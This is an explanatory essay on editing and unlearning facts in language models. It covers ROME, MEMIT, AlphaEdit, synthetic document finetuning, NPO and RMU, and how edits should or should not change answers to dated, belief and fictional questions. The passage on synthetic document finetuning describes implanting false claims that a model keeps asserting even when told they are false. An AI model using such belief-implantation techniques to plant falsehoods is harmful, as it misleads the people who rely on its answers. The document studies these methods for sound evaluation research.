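# Keeping fact edits out of belief, fiction and historical contexts

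## How facts are edited into, and removed from, a language model

A large language model answers factual questions using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some of its answers are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining the whole model to fix one is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore developed ways to change single answers in a trained model, and related ways to make a model stop giving an answer at all.

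Suppose an engineer edits an old model so that it calls Pluto a dwarf planet instead of a planet. A user then asks how many planets astronomers counted in 1990. The correct answer is still nine, because astronomers did not reclassify Pluto until 2006. A model that now answers eight has wrongly applied the edit to 1990.

The engineer has made a *fact edit*, a change to a model meant to give it a new answer to one factual question. *Unlearning* is a change meant to stop a model from using or stating certain knowledge, whether or not anything replaces it. A *plain question*, such as "Is Pluto a planet?", asks how things are now and mentions no date, believer or story. A *framed question*, such as the one about 1990, asks how things were at a past time, what someone believes or says, or what holds in a story. The *scope* of an edit is the set of questions whose answers it should change. A *leak*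 occurs when the edited model gives the new answer to a framed question whose answer should have stayed the same, for example by saying there were eight planets in 1990.

### A fact as subject, relation and object

Most researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, or (s, r, o), such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A prompt states the subject and relation, and the model completes it with the object. An edit changes only the object, so the Pluto edit turns (Pluto, is classified as, planet) into (Pluto, is classified as, dwarf planet). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish this kind of modification from injection, which supplies an answer where the model had none.

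This description leaves out much of what someone wants when they ask for an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in practice, editing changes the model's output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one. The editing method typically receives only that prompt and answer, without a source, evidence or any conversation that would help interpret the claim.

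The triple also has no slot for a date, a believer or a story. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, require that a list of edits contain no conflicts, which they define as pairs of entries with the same subject and relation but different objects. By that rule, the list cannot contain both "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is a dwarf planet", though each was the accepted classification in its own time. An engineer could write the date into the relation ("was classified in 1990 as"), but that makes a second fact with its own entry. The researchers say that their format does not cover temporal reasoning. It also does not cover reversal, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

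### How ROME writes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known *locate-and-edit method*. These methods find the weights thought to hold a fact and rewrite them directly.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model stores facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the internal representation of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one clean internal state at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. Restoring states just before the answer helped, as expected. The more surprising effect was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name (a token is a word or piece of a word), where restoring a single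 state recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of that effect came through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed little there. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when it reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the model produces the answer.

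ROME picks one such block and treats its second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. A key is the list of numbers that enters the matrix and here represents the subject. A value is the list that comes out and represents what the model recalls about that subject. To write a fact, ROME chooses a key `k*` for the subject and a value `v*` for the new fact, then changes W so that `k*` produces `v*`.

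To compute the key, ROME runs the model on texts that end in the subject's name and records the numbers entering W at the name's last token. Those numbers depend somewhat on the words before the name, so ROME generates 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts each in front of the name, and averages the results. To find the value, it keeps the weights fixed and searches for the output of W that, when substituted at that token, makes the new object most likely after the prompt. This search also uses the random snippets, and it includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that editing the Space Needle's location does not also change what kind of thing the model treats it as.

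The last step is a single formula. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, a retest of one of ROME's successors, give it in simplified form:

`W' = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)`

The bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants for `k*` and the value the matrix gives now. The rest of the formula determines what fraction of that difference is added to the output for any other key q, which is the dot product of `k*` and q divided by the dot product of `k*` with itself.

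For example, suppose each key has two numbers and the edited key `k*` is (1, 0). That key gets the whole change, a key of (0, 1) gets none, and a key of (0.98, 0.20) gets 98% of it. If (1, 0) is the key for "Pluto" in a plain question and (0.98, 0.20) is its key in "In 1990, astronomers classified Pluto as a", the historical prompt gets almost the entire edit.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, and how close these two would be has to be measured. But ROME's design makes overlap more likely, because it averages the key over random preceding text so that the edit will hold whatever comes before the name. If the date comes after the name, as in "Pluto, in 1990, was classified as a", the key is identical to that of a plain question that opens with "Pluto", because tokens in these models can't draw on later ones. Only later layers, which receive both the rewritten value and the date, can then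 distinguish 1990 from today. They may do so, which is why a 98% share of the change in one block's output doesn't mean a 98% chance of a leak.

The full version of ROME also weights the update by key statistics. It replaces the `k*` on the right of the formula with `C⁻¹k*`, where C records how the numbers in keys vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text. This gives the update that least disturbs the other keys in that sample. In the toy case, if C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the share reaching (0.98, 0.20) drops from 98% to 88%, which helps somewhat. But C summarizes text in general and holds no information about which questions this edit should affect.

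The question in the opening example does not contain the word "Pluto", so an edit stored at Pluto's key can affect the answer only to the extent that the model forms a similar key while working out the number of planets. A ROME-edited model might well answer nine simply because the edit did not spread to this question.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, writes thousands of facts at once. ROME forces the matrix to return exactly the new value for one key, whereas MEMIT solves one least-squares problem for the whole batch. The solution is the change to the matrix that brings all the new keys close to their new values while moving the values of existing keys as little as possible. MEMIT has no list of the existing keys, so it approximates them with the same kind of statistic that ROME uses. It also spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth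 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights), with each layer supplying part of the change needed at the last one. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, the figure was 50.2%, and its performance had already begun to degrade at 32 edits.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to limit the damage that edits do to the rest of the model. It collects keys from 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which those keys have almost no extent, and confines every update to those directions. Multiplying such an update by a protected key gives roughly zero, so the values for the protected facts barely change. A further term protects facts edited earlier in the sequence, though less strictly. After 2,000 sequential edits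 to Llama 3 8B, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% for MEMIT. The protection covers the sampled keys and others that lie among them, but there is no particular reason to expect it to cover a framed question about the edited subject. It is incomplete even for ordinary facts. On neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the share of correct preferences fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results, then continued to 5,000 edits, where success on the edited facts dropped to 48 or 49% in all four models they tried. On Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, the method failed at 2,000. They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, but could not determine whether the method or its released code was the cause.

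### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, without first locating where the model stores the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. One of their claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the tag from the training loss. Without the tag and the web pages,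 the model mentioned the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions, which is itself a failure of scope.

SDF implants a fact more deeply than locate-and-edit methods do. When asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, the SDF models tended to use the false temperature. AlphaEdit, for which the researchers had to split the same story into single-sentence edits, mostly failed such tests. SDF models also kept asserting the claim when told that they had just been trained on something false, although claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were much less robust. Researchers have since used SDF for more than one-off edits. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic documents about how the model should behave, before the finetuning meant to instil that behaviour.

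For the Pluto edit, documents can contain information that a triple cannot. For example, a synthetic textbook can include the fact that astronomers counted nine planets until 2006, if the person who designs the documents chooses to put it there.

### Unlearning objectives

Unlearning usually uses two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains what the method should remove, and the *retain set* contains what it should preserve. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adopts the strict version of the task, in which the goal is a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. Much of the research on unlearning uses three training objectives.

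Gradient ascent is the simplest removal method. Ordinary training lowers a loss that measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and gradient ascent raises the same loss on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent alone soon reduces performance on other tasks to zero and turns the model's output to gibberish. They attribute this to updates that don't weaken as the model forgets. Training pushes down the probability of an already very unlikely answer as strongly as that of an answer the model still gives, so the weights keep changing without limit. Many methods therefore add a second term that rewards good prediction on the retain set.

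Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss so that the push fades. Write p for the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, and p₀ for the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average of

`(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)`

where β is a positive setting. Differentiating shows that each example pulls with the force it would have under gradient ascent, multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). At the start p equals p₀ and the multiplier is 1. With β at 1, once an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the method has nearly stopped pushing. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, methods using NPO were the first to get reasonable results when asked to forget half of the data or more.

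Both objectives act on the model's answers, whereas representation misdirection (RMU) acts on its internal states. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the training as pushing the model's representations of forget data toward a random vector while keeping its representations of retain data near those of the original model. The vector's direction stays fixed throughout training, and its length is an adjustable setting. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) covers a variant that adapts the length to the size of the original representation.

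What an unlearning method removes and what it keeps depend heavily on the training examples. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a close relative of RMU that steers toward a "novice" direction instead of a random one. It cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a broad exam-style benchmark by only 1.5 points. But it also removed a good deal of introductory virology and computer security, because the retain set was general Wikipedia text and training did not specifically preserve those subjects. Similarly, training directly preserves answers to framed questions such as "What did people believe about this in 1990?" only if the retain set includes questions of that kind.

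### The usual scores

Editing papers usually grade their methods on three scores. *Efficacy* is success on the edited question. The *paraphrase score*, which some papers call generalization, is success on rewordings of that question. *Specificity* is the share of answers about other subjects that remain correct after the edit.

The details vary with the test set. On zsRE, a collection of questions and answers, the new object has to be the model's top choice, and the specificity test uses one unrelated fact per edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues found this specificity test too easy, because an edit is most likely to affect subjects similar to the edited one, so they built a harder set, CounterFact. Each of its 21,919 records contains a *counterfactual edit*, which installs a falsehood in order to test a method. A falsehood works better than a truth because the model is unlikely to have given it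 a high probability already. Each record also includes two paraphrases and ten questions about neighbouring subjects, chosen because the old object is true of them. An edit succeeds if the model assigns the new object a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. For neighbours, the old object must be more probable than the new one. ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for neighbours, compared with 78.1% for neighbours before editing. Papers often also measure whether the edited model still writes fluent text that fits the new fact.

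Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that also tests what follows from each one. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name Prince as that person's sibling, and its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. These questions test more of the model's knowledge, but they too are about the world after the edit.

For Pluto, the usual scores would check that the edited model calls it a dwarf planet, does so when the wording changes, and still calls Neptune a planet. None of them tests the edited fact in a belief, fictional or historical context, so a model that wrongly says astronomers recognized eight planets in 1990 could pass all three.

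## Deciding which answers an edit should change

To count leaks, an engineer needs to know the right answer to each framed question after the edit. A single edit can change some of these answers but not others. The engineer can work out most of them by asking why they are making the edit, and then whether the question is about the world, somebody's beliefs or a story.

### Corrections and updates

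A *correction* replaces an answer that was never true, while an *update* replaces one that was true until the world changed. Counterfactual edits are based on neither an error nor a change in the world, which creates other problems. Removal requests raise the separate question of what the model may still mention.

The difference between a correction and an update matters most for questions about the past, and Pluto has examples of both. In the early 1930s astronomers estimated that Pluto had about the same mass as the Earth. The discovery of its moon Charon in 1978 let them measure the mass properly, and it is about 0.2% of the Earth's. Suppose a model gives the 1930s estimate as fact. Replacing it is a correction because Pluto never had the mass of the Earth. The answer to "What was Pluto's mass in 1931?" should therefore change too. Reclassifying Pluto as a dwarf planet is an update. "Planet"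 was the accepted classification until August 2006, so the edit should not change answers about how astronomers classified Pluto before then.

Astronomers adopted a new definition of a planet in 2006, but Pluto itself did not change, and by the new definition it was already a dwarf planet in 1990. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) counts shifts in "evolving cognitive paradigms" as updates along with changes in the world, which seems right for an edit to how people classify something. But "Was Pluto a planet in 1990?" still has two readings. The answer is yes if the question is about the classification used at the time, and no if it is about whether Pluto met today's definition. Where possible, a test question should avoid this ambiguity, for example by asking "How many planets did astronomers count in 1990?"

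To tell a correction from an update, the engineer has to check whether the old answer was ever true and, if so, until when. Some edits are partly both. Suppose a model names Adams as the head of a company that Baker ran until 2024 and Chen has run since. Changing Adams to Chen corrects the answer to "Who runs the company?" But the right answer for 2020 is Baker, which is neither the model's old answer nor its new one. No rule for spreading or containing the edit will produce that answer, so the engineer has to supply it separately.

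### Revising beliefs and updating them

Logicians worked on this distinction long before language models were edited. The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. The set can change by *expansion*, which adds a sentence and removes nothing, by *contraction*, which removes a sentence, or by *revision*, which adds a sentence while keeping the whole set consistent. To revise by p, one first contracts by not-p, then expands by p. Contraction usually leaves a choice about what else to give up, and the guiding idea is to lose as little as possible, starting with the beliefs that explain least.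 The revised set always includes the new sentence, and the theory has no explicit representation of time.

That last feature causes problems. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that the AGM rules suit new information about a world that has stayed the same, and that updating beliefs after the world changes needs different rules. Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through their best-known example. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and can't tell which. They send in a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. Afterwards they know that the book is not on the table.

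This news contradicts nothing the observer believed, so AGM revision simply adds it. Combined with the belief that one or the other is on the table, it implies that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table to begin with, the magazine was on the floor, and moving the book would leave it there. Katsuno and Mendelzon's *update* procedure applies the news to each possibility separately and changes each as little as necessary. If the book was on the table, nothing is there now, and if the magazine was on the table, it still is. The observer should therefore conclude that the book is on the floor and stay undecided about the magazine.

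If the observer had instead switched on a light and seen that the book wasn't on the table, the AGM answer would have been correct. Nothing would have moved, so what the observer saw would also have been true of the room before the light came on.

Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each sentence. The original belief is then "either the book or the magazine is there at time 1". Switching on the light adds "no book at time 1", so the magazine must be there at time 1. The robot's work adds "no book at time 2", which implies nothing about time 1. Likewise, an edit that reclassifies Pluto adds a sentence dated 2006 and leaves the one dated 1990 unchanged, while an edit that corrects Pluto's mass replaces the figure for every date.

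Aravanis proves that some update procedures satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules but still give the same odd results as AGM revision. To prevent this, he adds a rule that a change to a possible situation must not alter anything unrelated to the new information. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

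Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, questions whether update and revision differ much. He agrees with earlier work that, for a fixed set of starting beliefs, revising is much the same as updating, and he reduces the formal difference to two conditions that revision satisfies in a stronger form. In his example, an agent believes that the lights in rooms A and B are either both on or both off. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has been in either room, the agent should conclude that the light in A is on too. If the agent instead sees a robot enter B, where a motion sensor turns on the light, the agent can't conclude anything about A. The agent learns in both cases that the light in B is on, but what it should conclude about A depends on how that light came to be on.

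For model editing, I would take Bonanno's example as support for the distinction rather than an argument against it.

A locate-and-edit method receives the equivalent of "the light in B is on" without the reason it came on, so whoever makes the edit has to supply that reason. The other criticisms concern the exact rules for updating, and an engineer who only needs to know whether the 1990 answer should change can rely on the dates.

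### What someone believed

Dates alone don't settle whether an edit should change answers about what people thought. "Pluto is a dwarf planet and Neptune is a planet" is true exactly when both halves are true, so an edit to the first half should carry through to the whole. The truth of "Tombaugh believed that Pluto was a planet" depends instead on what Tombaugh thought. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 and took it for a planet, so a later change in Pluto's status should not affect the answer.

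Philosophers have studied this since Gottlob Frege raised a puzzle about it in 1892. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates the puzzle with Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. They are the same man, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" must either both be true or both be false. Yet replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" in "Lois believes that Superman is strong" seems to make a true sentence false. Frege explained this by saying that a name inside a belief report stands for a way of thinking about the person, and Lois has two ways of thinking about this man.

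Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, showed that belief reports also have a reading on which the swap is allowed. His character Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat acting suspiciously, and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Ralph will sincerely deny that Ortcutt is a spy, so "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is false. But there is a man whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and that man is Ortcutt. Quine therefore separates believing *that* Ortcutt is a spy from believing *of* Ortcutt that he is one. The second relates Ralph to the man himself, however he is described. In this second sense Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, though Quine does not think this means Ralph contradicts himself.

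This affects how to word a test. After the Pluto edit, a model that is asked "Which dwarf planet did Tombaugh believe to be a planet?" should answer "Pluto", because "dwarf planet" is the questioner's description, not Tombaugh's. "Did Tombaugh believe that a dwarf planet was a planet?" could be answered yes or no, so it makes a poor test item.

Some philosophers reject Frege's conclusion and hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, even though saying so would be misleading. The Pluto case doesn't depend on who is right, because that dispute is about two names for one thing, and "planet" and "dwarf planet" name different categories.

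For most edits, an answer about a belief should follow the believer's evidence. Tombaugh died in 1997, before Pluto was reclassified in 2006, so the answer about his view of Pluto stays the same. Astronomers today know about the reclassification, so the answer about them changes, although a careful answer would say "most astronomers" because some planetary scientists still reject the new definition. Someone who has had no news since 2005 presumably still thinks there are nine planets, even if the question is asked today.

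The same rule applies to corrections, where it is easy to change too few answers. Astronomers in 1931 estimated Pluto's mass at about the Earth's, so correcting the mass should not change the model's answer about their estimate. But suppose the model wrongly dated Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto to 1932. Nobody at the time made that error, so correcting the year to 1930 should also change the model's answer about when Tombaugh thought he had found Pluto. An engineer who protects every belief question from every edit would leave that answer wrong.

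People's sincere statements are usually the best evidence of what they believed. Philosophers use the term *disquotation* for the inference that someone who sincerely and competently accepts a sentence, on reflection, believes what it expresses. An engineer can label a question about someone's belief by finding such a statement. If there is none, the right answer may be that nobody knows.

Hase and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. On one view, a language model has no beliefs of its own and simulates the various people whose writing it learned from, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit without context should change. They suggest that this may be one reason edits fail to carry over between contexts, since different contexts may lead the model to simulate different people. They also note that training chatbots to be truthful may give them something closer to a single view of the world,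 but nobody knows how far this goes. Either way, the engineer can specify that the edit should change the model's own answer and not its account of Tombaugh.

### "Knew" and "discovered"

Some verbs used like "believed" also imply that the belief was true. For example, nobody can know that Pluto has the mass of the Earth if it doesn't. "Discovered that", "realized that" and "learned that" also imply truth, while "thought", "said" and "claimed" don't.

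Correcting Pluto's mass should therefore change the answer to "Did astronomers know in 1931 that Pluto was about as massive as the Earth?" from yes to no, even though they believed it. It should also change answers about whether a belief was correct. For example, the answer to "Were astronomers in 1931 wrong about Pluto's mass?" should change from no to yes.

An update doesn't change what people knew in the past. Astronomers in 1990 still count as having known that Pluto was officially classified as a planet, because it was true then. The present-tense answer does change, because nobody can now know that Pluto is officially a planet.

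To know something, a person must believe it, and it must be true. Astronomers in 1931 did not know that Pluto had 0.2% of the Earth's mass, because they didn't believe it. A model that learned to put the corrected figure after every "knew" would wrongly attribute to them a measurement that nobody made until decades later.

"Discovered" followed by a noun is less strict than "discovered that". Tombaugh discovered Pluto however Pluto is classified, so the edit should not change the answer to "What did Tombaugh discover in 1930?" But if the model's answer was "the ninth planet", the edit should change it to something like "Pluto, which astronomers then classified as the ninth planet".

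### What happens in a story

An edit about the world should not change a model's answers about what a text states outright. In H. P. Lovecraft's "The Whisperer in Darkness", written in the year Pluto was discovered, the narrator reports that astronomers have glimpsed a ninth planet beyond Neptune and named it Pluto. Answers about that story should still call Pluto a ninth planet, even if an edit changes its real-world status.

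Readers also take many things to be true in a story even though the text never mentions them. David Lewis, in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), gives the example that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. The stories never state this, but readers can infer it from his Baker Street address and a map. Whether an edit should change this unstated background depends on where it comes from, which is harder to determine.

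Lewis offered two analyses based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Both consider the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact instead of making it up. There are many such worlds because the text leaves much open.

Lewis's *fact-based* analysis (his Analysis 1) compares the worlds where the teller is reporting fact with the actual world. A claim is true in the story if some such world where the claim holds is closer to the actual world than any where it fails. Facts about the actual world therefore settle what the text leaves open. His *belief-based* analysis (Analysis 2) replaces the actual world with the worlds that fit what the story's original community openly believed, and the claim has to pass the comparison for every one of those worlds. A belief is open if more or less everyone holds it, more or less everyone thinks that the others hold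 it, and so on.

The two differ on the snake in Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of The Speckled Band* (1892), in which a doctor murders one stepdaughter and tries to murder the other. In Tearle's (2017) summary, Holmes deduces that a dummy bell rope served as a bridge for a venomous snake to enter the room and climb down onto the bed. The zoologist Carl Gans objected in a 1970 article on how snakes move, quoted in Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014). He identified the snake as a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and can't perform the gripping "concertina" movement that climbing a rope requires. Gans concluded that either the snake reached its victim some other way or the case is still open.

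If an engineer corrects a model's belief that Russell's vipers can climb ropes, the fact-based analysis implies that the model's account of the murder in the Sherlock Holmes story should change too. The story never quite states that Holmes was right, so there are worlds where all of it is told as fact, vipers are as they are in ours, and Holmes made a mistake. Those worlds are closer to ours than any in which vipers climb ropes. Lewis was wary of this reasoning, but he accepted that if the fact-based analysis is right, Gans is right that Holmes was mistaken.

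On the belief-based analysis, the account should stay as it was, because what Gans wrote in 1970 can't change what Victorian readers took for granted. They may have had no shared opinion about vipers and ropes. In that case the analysis may leave the snake's route unsettled, but the correction wouldn't affect that.

However, Holmes calls the snake a swamp adder, not a Russell's viper. In an essay on the San Diego Natural History Museum's website, the herpetologist Laurence Klauber argued that a Russell's viper doesn't fit the description. An adult would weigh four or five pounds, far too much to balance on the dead doctor's head as the snake in the story does. Even on the fact-based analysis, then, a correction about Russell's vipers affects the story only if the snake was one.

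Later philosophers have not settled the matter. Gregory Currie, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), proposed that a claim is true in a story if an informed reader could reasonably infer that its fictional teller believes it. By that test, the snake probably does climb the rope in the story, since the teller gives every sign of believing Holmes. Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), imagined a people who think the Earth is flat and tell a tale of sailors venturing far out to sea. The sailors are in danger of falling off the edge if the tale's background comes from the tellers' shared beliefs, but not if it comes from the facts. Walton thought that neither principle worked for every story. Stacie Friend, in "The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds" (2017), sided more with the facts. On her view, readers assume that whatever is really true is also true in the story, unless the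 work excludes it. One could still argue that a detective story excludes its detective getting the solution wrong.

Since philosophers haven't settled this question, engineers shouldn't mark a model wrong for either answer about how the snake got to the bed. "What does Holmes conclude about the bell rope?" is a much better question because it asks about a character's belief, which the text makes clear, and its answer is the same on all of these views.

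### Edits that install a falsehood

Researchers mostly test editing methods with counterfactual edits, which often don't determine the right answers. For example, an edit might put the Space Needle in London. If the edit represents a change in the world, the tower was in Seattle in 1990 and has since moved. If it represents a correction, the tower was always in London. The edit doesn't specify which interpretation is meant, so a question about 1990 has no right answer until someone chooses one.

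Hase and colleagues call a wider version of this the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it's unclear what probability the model should give to Obama being American. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several plausible addresses and little reason to prefer one. Lewis's method of picking the world most like ours helps in some cases, but in others nobody can say which world that is. The problem is worse for more drastic edits. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

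Even a true edit can leave some answers uncertain. Suppose biologists find a new species and the model learns that it is a vertebrate. This should change the probability that the species is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about by how much. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that took this into account.

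They responded by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and set the dependencies between facts by hand. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They generated sentences from this world, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related answer should have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. The method gives a precise standard, but only for a world whose rules the researchers wrote.

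In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) define an edit's *deduction anchor* as the old knowledge that stays true throughout the edit, and its *editing boundary* as everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. To make the edit, one removes any old knowledge that conflicts with the boundary, adds the new fact, and draws the consequences.

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. If the anchor includes "Tokyo is in Japan", the tower is now in Japan, and the old belief that it is in France must be dropped. If the anchor instead includes "the Eiffel Tower is in France", then Tokyo must be in France. Both results are consistent, and the edit alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

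Liu and colleagues argue that earlier research made one of two mistakes. Some of it in effect used an empty anchor, so only rewordings of an edit followed from it. The model then keeps both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the tower is in France", which can't both be true once the tower is in Tokyo. They say Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits makes the opposite mistake of keeping every old belief that doesn't directly contradict the edit, which leaves the same two sentences and the same contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the edited model would have no basis for preferring one answer to another.

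They expected real models to become less certain in response, and tested this by putting a false statement in the prompt. They told models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models' confidence in their top answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better.

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true. They had GPT-3.5 discard the CounterFact edits that could not happen as future events and write a short description for each of the rest. It also wrote five questions with answers for each edit, including at least one question that the description leaves undecided, where the right answer is "I don't know". Llama 2 7B was noticeably more certain of its answers when given the event description than when given only the bare fact. Liu and colleagues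 also trained models on questions and answers that the models themselves had generated from the event, which improved factual consistency by more than 55% over existing methods.

Describing an event helps with framed questions because an event happens at a particular time. "Engineers dismantled the Space Needle and rebuilt it in London" changes where the tower is now but leaves it in Seattle in 1990. This doesn't work for falsehoods about the past, such as a different birthplace for someone long dead, which are presumably among the edits that GPT-3.5 discarded. The benchmark's answers are also only as accurate as GPT-3.5's inferences from a story it wrote.

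Anyone testing with a counterfactual edit can use the idea without using the benchmark. They can write down whether the falsehood is supposed to have always been true or to have become true at some date, and list the nearby facts that stay fixed. Slocum and colleagues could include both in the descriptions they write before generating synthetic documents. If a question still has no definite answer, testers should accept "I don't know" or leave the question out of the score.

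### The Pluto edit, question by question

The table applies this to a model trained before 2006 that an engineer then edits to call Pluto a dwarf planet. The "before" column gives the answer that was right when the model was trained, and the "after" column gives the answer the model should give after the edit.

| Kind of question | Question | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Is Pluto a planet? | Yes | No, a dwarf planet | This is the answer the edit is meant to change |
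| Plain | How many planets are there in the solar system? | Nine | Eight | It follows from the edit |
| Dated | How many planets did astronomers count in 1990? | Nine | Nine | The reclassification came in 2006 |
| Dated | Was Pluto a planet in 1990? | Yes | Yes by the classification of the time, no by today's definition | The question has two readings |
| Belief | Did Tombaugh believe that Pluto was a planet? | Yes | Yes | He died before the reclassification |
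| Belief | What do most astronomers today consider Pluto to be? | A planet | A dwarf planet | They know about the 2006 decision |
| Knowledge | Did astronomers know in 1990 that Pluto's official classification was "planet"? | Yes | Yes | It was true in 1990, and an update leaves that alone |
| Knowledge | Do astronomers know that Pluto is officially a planet? | Yes | No | "Know" implies truth, and it is no longer true |
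| Knowledge | What did Tombaugh discover in 1930? | Pluto | Pluto | He discovered the object, whatever its classification |
| Fiction, stated | In "The Whisperer in Darkness", is Pluto a ninth planet? | Yes | Yes | The narrator reports it |
| Fiction, unstated | In a 1950 novel set in 2020 that never mentions the planets, how many are there? | Nine | Disputed: eight on Lewis's fact-based analysis, nine on his belief-based one | The facts have changed, but the beliefs of readers in 1950 have not |

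## Questions about the past

Most of the evidence on leaks comes from dated questions, such as how many planets astronomers counted in 1990. Databases record when facts were true, so researchers can write thousands of these questions with known answers. Standard editing methods do badly on them because replacing a fact usually destroys the old answer for earlier dates too, even when the edit specifies when the new answer took effect.

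### The AToKe benchmark

Yin and colleagues built the first systematic test, AToKe (Assessment of Temporal Knowledge Editing). They took dated facts from YAGO, a database drawn largely from Wikipedia, and joined those with the same subject and relation into chains. One chain lists the heads of the US government and the years each served. They questioned GPT-J about each chain and treated the latest fact it could recall as its current knowledge. This left 8,820 chains, each starting from that fact. To every chain they added an invented future fact, with dates running up to 2028, so that the test would still include facts that newer models had not been trained on.

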